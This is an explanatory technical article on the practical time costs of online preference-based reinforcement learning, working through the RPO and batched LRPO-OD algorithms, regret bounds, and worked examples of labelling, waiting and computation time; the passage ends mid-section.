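# Practical limits of learning from human preferences online: the time taken by repeated reinforcement learning and by asking a person in every round

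## How a round of preference learning works and where the time goes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally an engineer writes the reward as a formula, but for many tasks nobody knows how to do this. It is hard, for example, to define a clean table in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and an agent that optimises a slightly wrong formula can do something nobody wanted. Preference learning takes the reward from people's judgements instead. A person compares two recorded stretches of the agent's behaviour and says which is better, and a program works out what reward would explain the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates the idea to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. The name "reinforcement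 learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later, and its best-known use is now in training large language models.

Preference learning is online when the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and people keep judging it, during training. Many online algorithms with mathematical guarantees need an answer from a person and a complete reinforcement-learning run in every round. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list both as practical limitations of one of their own algorithms. They write that the repeated training runs can cause high latency, "especially in continuous state spaces", and that asking a person for feedback in every round is impractical. How much these limitations matter depends on how long a training run takes and how long an answer takes to arrive, neither of which the guarantees include.

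### The loop

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on pole balancing, which is simple enough to illustrate the basic terms. A cart carries a hinged pole, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and how fast it is tipping. An *action* is what the agent does, here a push. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes with a little randomness. The *reward* is a number for each combination of state and action. The agent needs a policy that makes the expected total reward as high as possible, with later rewards usually counting for slightly less. A *trajectory* is a record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took over a stretch of time.

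A *continuous state space* is one in which quantities such as the angle of the pole can take any value in a range. A program can't list every such state in a table and compute the best action for each, as it can for a small board game. Instead it has to train an approximation, usually a neural network, on a large amount of experience, which takes time.

In the simpler of the two algorithms of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, one round goes like this:

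1. The program takes two policies, the one it has just trained and the one from the round before.
2. It runs both and records a trajectory from each.
3. It shows the two trajectories to a *labeller*, whoever answers the questions, and gets back one bit: the first is better, or the second is. This is one *preference query*.
4. It refits its estimate of the reward to all the answers so far.
5. It draws a reward at random from around that estimate, spreading the draw more widely where the answers have settled less, and trains a policy that is near-optimal for the drawn reward. Then it goes back to the start.

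The random draw is for exploration. A program that always trained on its best estimate could keep showing the labeller similar behaviour, and its errors about other behaviour would then go uncorrected.

Step 5, the *inner solve*, does not involve the labeller. The fitted reward scores every action while the policy trains, so a modest number of human answers can support a very large amount of practice. On the pole task, ordinary reinforcement learning used the true reward about 4.9 million times, while the preference-based algorithm used at most 150 comparisons from its labeller. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed their method to reduce human labelling in the same way, because their agents needed far more hours of experience than a person could feasibly score directly.

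### From answers to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to answers. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of trajectories A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the current estimate gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. The prediction is 50 percent when the totals are equal and 95 percent when A leads by 3. Adding 10 to both totals changes nothing, because the prediction depends only on the difference. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other.

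To fit the reward, the program looks for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable under the formula. If the labeller in the example picks B, to which the model gave a probability of only 27 percent, the fit moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order, as far as the earlier answers allow. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with only the weights unknown. The fit is then an ordinary logistic regression, which standard software solves efficiently, so step 4 should seldom delay a round.

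The formula implies that a labeller almost never errs when the gap is large enough, but real people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which caps the predicted probability at 95 percent. They also let people call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, and close to none if the model could already predict it. Learning a task therefore takes many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who compared several hundred to several thousand pairs for each task.

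### Two words that cause confusion

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is a black box that answers a question in a single operation. Researchers on preference learning use the word for two different kinds of black box.

One meaning of "oracle" is the labeller, the source of the comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses a "comparison oracle" to represent human evaluators. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same sense in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, where they describe the high cost of oracle feedback as the obstacle to scaling. In experiments, though, this oracle is often a program. Christiano and colleagues ran many of their tests with a "synthetic oracle" that looked up the true reward of both clips and replied at once. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*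 (2026), robotics experiments usually use such a program because real human preferences cost too much. It is better described as a *synthetic labeller*, since it needs no time to look at the clips and is always available.

The other box is the *RL oracle*, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a near-optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define theirs as returning, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. In practice, a training run of an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps) serves as the oracle, without a guarantee that its policy meets this standard.

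Both usages tend to obscure how long oracle calls take. A proof counts each call as one unit, so a theorem about the number of rounds is the same whether a call takes a second or a week. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues require their RL oracle to run in polynomial time, but this limits only how fast the running time can grow as the problem gets harder or the tolerances get tighter.

"Per-step feedback" is ambiguous too. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that a person compares trajectories "at each step", and later that their improved algorithm no longer pauses "at each timestep" for labels. Both times they mean a round, one pass through the whole loop. Elsewhere a time step is a single action of the agent, and feedback at that scale is a different way of teaching. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), a person watches the agent act and gives numerical scores in real time. Even there, the method matches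 each score to several recent states and actions rather than to a single action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes how the older TAMER system likewise divided one score among the latest decisions when they came too fast to score separately.

Asking a person for an answer in every round demands much less of them than asking them to score every action. In the pole experiment, each trajectory ran for 150 time steps, so a person scoring every action would have had to give 300 judgements to cover the two trajectories in one comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues regard scoring every action as generally impractical, partly because of the effort and partly because standard reinforcement learning needs each reward immediately, so the agent would stand idle while the person decided. Asking in every round can also leave the agent idle, but between training runs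 instead of between actions.

### Three costs and one sum

Someone who complains that preference learning is slow may have any of three costs in mind.

- *Labelling work* is the number of labels times the seconds per label. It is the time people spend judging, and roughly what a developer pays them for.
- *Waiting* is the number of rounds times the *turnaround*, the time from sending queries out to having usable answers back. A labeller may need five seconds to judge a pair and still not open the file until the next morning.
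- *Computation* is the number of inner solves times the time per solve.

Computing and labelling can cost similar amounts of money but take different amounts of time. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour, for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. The computer ran for about a day, and the labelling took about five hours.

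If every stage of a round has to finish before the next can start, the time on the clock is a sum over rounds:

elapsed time = sum over rounds of (solve time + rollout time + turnaround + labelling time).

Rollout time is the time needed to run the policies and record their trajectories. It is usually short in a simulator, but on a physical robot it is as long as the behaviour itself. Turnaround here excludes the seconds the labeller spends looking at the clips, to avoid counting the judging twice.

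Stages can also overlap, in which case adding up their times overstates the delay. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes in parallel: one trained the policy on the current reward estimate, one sent pairs of clips to people, and one refitted the reward as answers arrived. The slowest process then largely determines the delay, and the agent can keep training while it waits for answers. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this independence so important in practice that they made it a criterion for inclusion in their survey. However, the policy has to train on a reward that keeps changing, and Christiano and colleagues chose their training algorithms partly because they tolerate such changes. The per-round algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cannot overlap its stages this way, because each solve needs a reward fitted to the previous answer.

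Fixed overheads are another reason to count rounds separately from labels. In *Buy-in-Bulk Active Learning*, which is about teaching classifiers rather than agents, Yang and Carbonell model the cost of asking x questions at once as a·x^p + b. Here b is a set-up cost for each batch, a is the cost per question, and p is 1, or less than 1 if people speed up with practice. They compare this to blood tests, where the patient comes in and has blood drawn once whether the laboratory then runs one test or ten. A doctor who orders one test at a time, using each result to choose the next, will need the fewest tests, but a seriously ill patient may get worse in the meantime. Yang and Carbonell therefore weigh delay against the number of tests. They expect batches to need more questions in total, because no question in a batch can be chosen using the answers to the others.

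How often the loop stops for an answer depends on how the developer collects the data. In strictly online collection, the program sends one query and updates the reward with the answer before it produces the next behaviour. In batched collection, the program fixes a set of queries before it has any of their answers, and updates the reward once all the answers arrive. This is still online in the wider sense, because the program produces new behaviour after each batch. The robot-learning method *SENIOR* (2025) uses batched collection, with one setting for how often labelling sessions happen and another for the number of queries in each. In offline collection, all the behaviour that people will compare exists before learning starts.

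### An invented example

Suppose a project needs 1,000 labels and each takes 5 seconds, the upper end of what Christiano and colleagues measured for their contractors. These numbers are hypothetical but plausible. The labelling would take 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. This assumes, for now, that the labeller is always available and answers immediately, and that rollouts take no time.

With one query per round and a 6-second solve between answers (about the time per round in the pole experiment), each round takes 11 seconds and the project about 3 hours. This is feasible, though the labeller spends more than half of that time waiting. With a one-hour solve, the same project takes about 1,001 hours, or 42 days around the clock, and the labeller has to spend five seconds answering a query every hour, day and night.

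If the program instead asks in 20 batches of 50, the reward estimate stays fixed within each batch. The 50 solves then don't depend on each other, so a developer with enough machines can run them all at once. Each batch takes one hour of solving and about four minutes of labelling, and the project finishes in about 21 hours. On hardware that can run only one solve at a time, the 1,000 solves still take 1,000 hours.

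| How the 1,000 queries go out | Time per solve | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| One per round | 6 seconds | about 3 hours |
| One per round | 1 hour | about 42 days |
| 20 batches of 50, solves in parallel | 1 hour | about 21 hours |
| 20 batches of 50, solves one after another | 1 hour | about 42 days |

The labelling takes 83 minutes in every row. Batching lets the person do it in 20 sessions instead of 1,000, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the computation. Both batched rows contain 1,000 machine-hours of training, and the faster one spreads them over 50 machines. A program could take all 50 pairs in a batch from the behaviour of a single trained policy and so need only 20 solves, but that would be a different algorithm. The batched version by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues still trains a new policy for every pair of trajectories it collects, and they leave open whether fewer solves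 would be enough.

Turnaround time has a different effect, because every round adds the full delay. If each solve takes 6 seconds, as before, but the labeller works for an outside firm that returns answers the next day, a project with one query per round takes 1,000 days, or nearly three years, almost all of it waiting. With 20 batches it takes about 20 days, even if the solves run one after another, because together they need less than two hours. More labellers would shorten the judging within each batch but not the one-day delay. If batching raised the number of labels from 1,000 to 1,200, as Yang and Carbonell's argument suggests it might, the extra labelling would take 17 minutes.

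## Theory: algorithms that query a person and solve a control problem in every round

The example above took the number of labels as given. Theorists try to prove how many rounds an algorithm needs before its policy is good enough. If the algorithm asks one question and trains one policy in every round, the number of rounds is also the number of answers and training runs. Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), the simpler algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, works this way and is short enough to go through line by line.

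### RPO, line by line

Let d be the number of known features that make up the reward, and θ the vector of their unknown weights. Suppose the pole task had only two features: how long the pole stays up and how far the cart travels. One trajectory has totals of 9 and 4, the other 7 and 1, so they differ by x = (2, 3). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the labeller's answer depends only on 2θ₁ + 3θ₂, so it is evidence about only that combination of the weights.

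The algorithm keeps a *design matrix*, V = λI + Σ x xᵀ, to record which combinations the comparisons have tested. The sum runs over all comparisons so far. V is large in directions that many comparisons have tested, such as (2, 3). In an untested direction it stays at λ, a positive starting value that the developer sets.

The developer also chooses the number of rounds, T, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. Each round goes through the loop described earlier, written here as four lines that start with the draw:

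1. Draw a reward. The weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current estimate, with covariance β²V⁻¹. Because V is inverted, the draw varies little in well-tested directions and widely in the others. The factor β sets the overall width.
2. Call the RL oracle on the drawn reward. It returns a policy whose value is within 1/√T of the best possible for that reward.
3. Have the labeller compare one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's, and store the answer with the difference x. Reusing the old policy saves a second solve.
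4. Add x xᵀ to V and refit the weights by maximum likelihood.

The theory fixes β so that, with high probability, the true weights lie inside an ellipsoid around the estimate in every round. The ellipsoid is long in the directions where V is small, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

This version of RPO is designed to perform well while it learns. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also analyse a version for pure exploration, which centres the draws on zero instead of on the estimate. The agent then learns behaviour that will be informative to compare, whether or not the labeller is likely to approve of it. After the last round, the algorithm averages all its estimates of the weights and trains one final policy on the average.

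### Why the reward is drawn at random

Many earlier algorithms explore by optimism. Among all the rewards that are still plausible given the answers, an optimistic algorithm assumes the most favourable one and picks the policy that would do best under it. If the policy disappoints, the algorithm has learned something, and if it does not, so much the better. For preference learning with a comparison policy π′, the rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

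estimated value of π + β ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖,

where φ(π) is the policy's average feature vector and the distance ‖·‖ gives more weight to directions that the comparisons have tested little. The second term is the exploration bonus. It is large when π would behave differently from π′ in ways that the labeller has not yet judged.

The estimated value is easy to maximise because it is a sum over time steps. *Dynamic programming* finds the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the start. The bonus is not such a sum, because how far an action moves the average feature vector away from φ(π′) depends on what the agent does in other states and at other steps. Wu and Sun (2023) point out in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that standard dynamic programming therefore cannot maximise a bonus of this kind.

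Geometrically, the bonus is hard to maximise because it is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Going downhill leads to the lowest point of a bowl, but the highest point over a region with flat sides lies at a corner, and climbing may stop at a corner that is higher than its neighbours but not the highest of all. The corners correspond to policies without randomness. With 100 states and two actions, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰.

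Maximising a convex function is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Efroni, Merlis and Mannor that such bonuses are intractable even with a finite table of states and known dynamics. This describes the worst case, so a heuristic search might still do well on a particular problem, but a proof that assumes an exact maximum would not cover that search.

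A randomly drawn reward avoids the problem because it is an ordinary reward, and any RL method can train on it. But a draw is sometimes pessimistic, so the algorithm underrates behaviour it ought to try. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues adapt an argument from simpler decision problems to show that this doesn't happen too often. Whenever the true weights are inside the ellipsoid, the draw is optimistic with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), where π is now the number 3.14. This is about 8.6 percent, or one round in twelve, however many features there are. They then use the rounds with optimistic draws to bound the losses in all rounds. In d dimensions, though, a Gaussian draw typically lands about √d times as far out as the edge of the ellipsoid, which puts an extra factor of √d into their bounds.

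### A million rounds

*Regret* is the total value lost during learning because the policies were not optimal. In each round, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take the average shortfall of the two policies that ran, and they add this up over all T rounds. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret of RPO is at most of order

√(κd³T),

up to logarithms. The constant κ, explained below, measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. Since the total grows like √T, the average loss per round falls like 1/√T, and halving it takes four times as many rounds.

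A low average does not guarantee that the last policy is good. For that, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use the pure-exploration version and show that its final policy falls short of the optimum by at most about √(κd³/T). To get a policy within ε of the best possible, one therefore needs about

κd³/ε² rounds.

With d = 10 features, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, κd³/ε² is 10 × 1,000 / 0.01, or one million rounds, each requiring one answer and one solve. At five seconds per answer, the judging would take about 35 weeks at 40 hours a week. The solves would take 69 days at six seconds each and 114 years at one hour each. If each answer came back the next day, the project would last more than 2,700 years.

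These figures leave out constant factors and logarithms. With a 5 percent probability of failure, including the logarithms raises the million to about 25 billion. The formula is a bound that has to hold for the hardest problem satisfying the assumptions, so it does not predict performance in practice. On the pole task, RPO used at most 150 comparisons. The bound is more useful for showing how the guarantee scales. Doubling the number of features requires eight times as many rounds, and halving the error requires four times as many.

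### What κ measures

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the total rewards of two trajectories can differ by at most Δ, then

κ = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ).

| Largest difference Δ | Chance that the labeller picks the worse trajectory at that difference | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 |
| 2 | 12% | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | about 22,000 |

The last row shows where the exponential comes from. The size of a gap has to be estimated from how often the labeller picks the worse trajectory. If one trajectory wins 88 percent of the time, the gap must be about 2. At a gap of 10, the labeller picks the worse trajectory about once in 22,000 comparisons, so the first thousand answers would almost certainly look the same if the gap were 12. It is easy to learn which trajectory is better here, but an algorithm that weighs one feature against another also needs the size of the gap.

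In the million-round example, κ is 10, which corresponds to a largest gap of just over 2. A gap of 10 raises κ to about 22,000 and, with everything else unchanged, the bound to 2.2 billion rounds. Gaps of this size are not unusual. Wu and Sun allow a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so ten steps are enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes an endless task worth about 100 steps, rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 per step produce the same gap.

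People's answers are probably more informative in practice than the theory assumes. The proof takes κ as a maximum over every pair that could occur, while RPO compares successive policies, whose trajectories may be much closer in value. Wang, Liu and Jin conjecture in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that a local measure could replace the worst case and reduce the exponential dependence on the length of the task. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues replaced the theoretical width in their experiments with a formula that doesn't include κ, setting β in round t to 0.01 plus the larger of 1 and log t. This worked on a simple task, but their guarantee doesn't apply to this formula.

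### Why the training runs are slow

Almost all the computing in RPO happens in line 2, but this line can be fast in a small problem with finitely many states. When the dynamics are known, a program stores one value per state and repeatedly updates each value from those of the states that can follow, until the values converge.

A continuous state space has no such table. The cart and pole have four state variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals already gives 100 million entries. A robot arm with seven joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so the same grid would have 10²⁸ entries. The neural network that replaces the table converges slowly and needs many simulated steps, because adjusting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others, and because the estimates have to track a changing policy. PPO adds to these steps by collecting new experience after each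 policy update, since it is designed to learn from what the current policy does.

The proof also requires RPO to solve the control problem in each round to within an error of 1/√T, so that the errors over T rounds add up to at most √T, the same order of growth as the regret bound. With a million rounds, the tolerance is 0.001 and the solver's errors add up to at most 1,000. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow them to reach 10,000.

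Solving the control problem to a tighter tolerance takes more episodes. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* quotes a bound for a standard algorithm on finite tables, which needs about H³SA/ε² episodes to get within ε of the optimum, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. If RPO used this algorithm as its oracle, ε would be 1/√T, so the number of episodes would grow in proportion to T for each solve and to T² over all T rounds. For 10-step episodes, 100 combinations of state and action and a million rounds, the formula gives 100 billion episodes per solve. PPO has no comparable formula that a developer could use to check the tolerance. In the pole experiment, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues simply ran 30 PPO steps per round.

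Much of this work is repetitive, because the dynamics stay the same when the reward changes. A developer could start each training run from the previous policy, or explore once in a way that serves every later reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues regard exploring once as efficient in theory, but note that practical RL relies on policy optimisation, which doesn't reuse exploration in this way.

Besides the latency and the constant questions, the paper lists another practical limitation of RPO: it needs a label for every pair, although many comparisons are uninformative. Such comparisons are likely in RPO because successive draws become similar as the estimate settles, and so do the policies trained on them. The two trajectories then have nearly equal rewards, and the person's answer is nearly random. The paper's batched algorithm addresses both this problem and the constant questions.

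### Other ways to divide the work

*Dueling RL* (2021), by Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, uses an optimistic algorithm. According to Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, its regret bound for finite tables is of order κd√T, but the algorithm is computationally intractable. When d and κ are both 10, this bound and RPO's have the same leading factor, 100√T. When κ is larger than d, RPO's bound is smaller. The comparison is rough because the settings differ, but it gives no reason to think that making RPO tractable led to a much worse guarantee.

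Wu and Sun's algorithm also solves a control problem in every round, but with less computation, and it does not always ask a person. It assumes a *linear* environment, in which known features determine both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Like RPO, it fits a reward and adds Gaussian noise. It also adds noise to its estimates of future value, and then finds a policy by dynamic programming. It runs this policy and the previous one to get two trajectories. To decide whether to ask for a comparison, it draws pairs of plausible rewards, computes the difference between the trajectories under each reward, and averages how far apart the two results in a pair are. If two draws put the difference at 2.1 and 1.9, an answer would add little, but if they put it at 3 and −2, it is unclear even which trajectory is better. The algorithm asks only when this average exceeds a threshold,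 and otherwise goes on to the next round.

How many questions this saves depends on the problem. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of queries proportional to T in the worst case. Wu and Sun's regret bound is also weaker, of order d³√(κT), which is about 3,200√T for the same values of d and κ. But their query rule is designed to avoid asking a person in every round, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that existing approaches require a person's feedback at every round.

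In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin avoid repeated solves by placing an interface between the labeller and a standard RL algorithm, which runs only once. When the RL algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface compares the reward functions that are still consistent with the labeller's answers. If they all give roughly the same reward difference between this trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory, the interface returns that value without a query. If they don't, it requests the same comparison m times, converts the share of votes into a reward difference, and discards the reward functions that don't fit. With high probability, every reward it returns is accurate enough that the RL algorithm never has to retrain on a corrected one.

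Training therefore pauses only when a trajectory is new enough to cause disagreement. The m votes on a pair can be collected together, so the paper's bound on total queries can be divided by m to give the number of pauses, which is roughly proportional to d. But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues put the total at κ²d³/ε², which is ten million answers in the example where RPO's figure was one million. Up to constants and logarithms, that means about ten pairs with a million votes each. The votes must also be independent, but a person who has just judged a pair will probably give the same verdict again. Wang, Liu and Jin raise this doubt themselves about a related scheme in which one evaluator would rank many copies of the same two items.

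The same paper also presents P-OMLE, an algorithm that instead queries a person in every round and chooses each policy by an optimistic search over policies, rewards and models of the environment. The benefit is a bound on queries that grows only linearly with the complexity of the reward, while the interface's bound grows with the cube of that complexity. However, P-OMLE's bound includes an extra term for learning the dynamics, which the interface leaves to the RL algorithm.

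Researchers still design per-round algorithms, now for language models. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate two responses to a prompt in each round, ask which is better, and update the model. One response comes from the current model and the other from a copy that they refresh at fixed intervals. They train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on the comparisons, so they don't need to fit a separate reward model or run RL on it. They also add an optimistic bonus for responses unlike those that people have already compared. The bonus scores each pair of responses separately, which avoids the distance between averages that makes the older bonuses so hard to maximise.

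Zhang and colleagues also reduce the amount of computation. They evaluate the bonus on stored responses because generating new ones takes too long, and they update the inverse of the design matrix in on the order of d² operations, whereas inverting it afresh needs about d³. But in every round, the labeller still has to answer before the model can train, and the training objective includes all earlier comparisons.

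### What theorists count

The theorems above count rounds, episodes and answers, but not the time each takes. Wang, Liu and Jin argue, in a discussion of scheduling, that asking about every sample would force training to pause at each iteration, but none of their bounds include the length of the pause.

The omission can change which method looks best. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) counts only questions to the labeller. The goal is to recover a reward that explains the labeller's preferences everywhere, in a problem with a finite table of states and a labeller who never errs. At each of the H steps, the algorithm must rank all SA combinations of state and action by reward. If it must fix its questions in advance, it needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them in the worst case, since it might get any pair it skips wrong. If it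 can use each answer to choose the next question, the task becomes ordinary sorting. For example, if the labeller has said that a beats b and b beats c, the algorithm doesn't need to ask about a and c. The lower bound then drops to the order of HSA·log₂(SA).

With 25 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the program would ask 49,500 questions if they were fixed in advance, or about 6,600 if it chose them one by one, ignoring the constant in the second figure. By the measure that Drago and colleagues use, choosing one by one is clearly better. At five seconds per answer, it saves about 60 hours of judging. But if each answer comes back the next day, choosing one by one can take much longer. The 49,500 questions can all be sent at once, and a few labellers could finish them within the week, while the 6,600 would take 18 years if sent one at a time. Each of the ten steps has its own list to sort,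 so the program could ask one question about each list every day, but this would still take almost two years. Asking about several unrelated pairs from the same list at once could shorten this further, but the total number of questions does not show how many can be sent together.

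## Theory: asking for comparisons in batches

An algorithm can send questions out together only if it can choose each one without knowing the answers to the others. RPO cannot do this because every answer changes the estimate from which it draws the next reward. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues propose a second algorithm, LRPO-OD (lazy randomized preference optimization with optimal design), which keeps one estimate for many rounds and then asks about the behaviour from all those rounds at once. The design matrix V contains the feature differences x between trajectories but none of the labeller's answers, so the program can calculate how much a set of comparisons would add to V before anyone has judged them.

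### When to stop and ask

Alongside V, which covers the comparisons that the labeller has answered, the program keeps a second matrix, W, which also includes the pairs still waiting. The algorithm then runs like this:

1. Draw a reward from a Gaussian centred on the latest estimate of the weights, and train a policy on it with the RL oracle.
2. Run this policy and a fixed comparison policy, store the two trajectories without asking about them, and add xxᵀ to W.
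3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the determinant of W is more than 1 + C times what it was when the program last stopped to ask. The developer chooses the constant C.
4. Select questions from the stored pairs and send them all out in parallel.
5. When the answers are back, refit the weights, train a new comparison policy on the fitted reward, and return to step 1.

The determinant measures how precisely the comparisons determine the weights. For a fixed β, the volume of the ellipsoid that probably contains the true weights is proportional to 1/√det V. With C = 1, the program therefore stops when answers to the waiting pairs would shrink this volume by at least 29 percent. Counting pairs would be a cruder rule, since fifty pairs that all test the same combination of weights may give less information than five that test different ones. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take the determinant rule from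 a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári on linear bandits, which are decision problems without states.

The disadvantage is that the program explores with out-of-date information during a batch. The determinant rule limits the damage, because if det W is at most 1 + C times det V, the squared uncertainty in any single direction is also at most 1 + C times what it would be with W. The random draws are then at most √(1 + C) times wider than they need to be. This factor carries over into the regret, which is at most of order

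√((1 + C)κd³T),

again up to logarithms. With C = 1, the bound is 41 percent higher than RPO's. The theorem covers only regret, however. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues don't prove a guarantee about the final policy for LRPO-OD, as they do for the pure-exploration version of RPO.

### Choosing the questions

In step 4, the program looks for the questions that would maximize the determinant of V. Statisticians call this *D-optimal design*, with D for determinant. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a design with the largest determinant also minimizes the uncertainty about the worst-covered candidate.

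In the earlier example with two features, how long the pole stays up and how far the cart travels, the pairs compared so far might have differed mostly in the first. V might then be a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 10, so its determinant is 1,000. The next three pairs of trajectories differ by (5, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3). After the first two, det W is 1,535. The third raises it to 2,791, more than double the starting value, so with C = 1 the program stops to ask for comparisons.

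It now selects questions greedily, each time taking the one that raises the determinant most:

| Question about the pair | det V if asked first | det V if asked second, after (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 1,250 | 2,385 |
| (4, 1) | 1,260 | 2,291 |
| (1, 3) | 1,910 | 2,820 |

The program selects the pair (1, 3) first, although its difference is the shortest, because it tests the neglected feature, and then selects it again. The program stops once det V reaches 2,791, the value it would get by asking about every pair once, so here it needs two answers instead of three.

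Finding the best possible selection is a hard combinatorial problem, but a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant. The theorem applies to functions with diminishing returns, and here each further question about the same thing adds less than the one before. In the example, the first question about (1, 3) raised the determinant by 91 percent and the second by 48 percent.

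LRPO-OD can save labels only by asking about some pairs more than once, as it does in the example. Every pair with a nonzero difference adds to the determinant, so a selection that leaves out one such pair and asks about the others only once falls short of the threshold. One person's answers to a repeated question are unlikely to be independent, as with the repeated votes in Wang, Liu and Jin's interface. A developer could send the repeats to different people, provided that they all judge by the same weights.

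Another weakness is that the determinant does not account for how predictable an answer is. Suppose the true weights were 0.1 and 1.5. The total rewards of the (1, 3) pair would then differ by 4.6, and the labeller would prefer the better trajectory 99 percent of the time. For (5, 0), the rewards would differ by only 0.5 and the labeller would prefer the better trajectory 62 percent of the time. The answer for (5, 0) is much less certain, yet the greedy rule selects (1, 3) twice and never selects (5, 0). A matrix that weighted each comparison by the uncertainty of its answer would correct for this. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues considered such a matrix for the confidence ellipsoid but preferred V because updating V and its inverse after each comparison takes little computation.

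### The number of batches

According to the theorem, LRPO-OD stops to ask at most

d/log(1 + C) · log(1 + T(LH)²/(λd))

times. L is the greatest possible length of the feature vector at one time step, and H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. Their product LH limits how long the feature totals of a whole trajectory can be.

The formula gives the number of times the determinant can grow by a factor of 1 + C. With d = 10 features and λ = 2, W starts at 2 in each of ten directions. If LH = 1, each comparison adds at most 1 to the sum of W's diagonal entries, so 10,000 rounds add at most 10,000. The determinant is largest when this total is spread evenly, which gives 1,002 in each direction, or 501 times the starting value. Because the determinant is the product over the ten directions, it grows by a factor of at most 501¹⁰. With C = 1, that is about 90 doublings, so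 there are at most about 90 batches. If LH = 100, the bound is about 220 batches.

If answers take a day to come back, asking a question in each of 10,000 rounds takes 27 years, while 90 batches take three months and 220 take a little over seven months. The judging takes up to 14 hours in all three cases. Longer projects need few extra batches, because doubling the number of rounds adds only about ten. For the million rounds in the earlier example, the bound with LH = 1 is about 156 batches.

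Each of the figures above should be 20 batches higher. The difference between two trajectories' feature totals can be twice as long as either total, so T(LH)² should be 4T(LH)², as it is elsewhere in the same paper.

The proof of this bound in the paper's appendix also contains an error, the claim that the greedy selection makes the determinant at least 1/(1 − 1/e), or 1.58, times as large as asking about every pair once would. This is false when the batch has a single pair, because there is nothing to select and the two determinants are equal. The greedy theorem applies to the logarithm of the determinant, and it guarantees only that the greedy selection doesn't make it too much smaller. The bound doesn't need this claim. Under the algorithm's stopping rule, det W grows by more than a factor of 1 + C from one stop to the next whichever questions the program selects, so the counting argument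 above applies with the corrected length.

The batches also differ greatly in size. If the comparisons have length 1 and cover the ten directions evenly, the determinant doubles whenever each direction grows by about 7 percent. This takes two pairs at the start and more than 600 near the end of 10,000 rounds. About half of the stops therefore fall within the first 700 pairs, when a session with the labeller lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes. A developer with slow labellers could avoid most of these stops by collecting those 700 pairs in one batch, but exploration would then be poorly directed for up to 700 rounds.

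A larger C reduces the number of batches but raises the regret bound, so the program needs (1 + C) times as many rounds to reach the same average loss. The table shows what it takes to match the guarantee for 10,000 rounds of RPO, ignoring constants and logarithms in the regret. It uses the paper's formula with LH = 1 and assumes one label per round.

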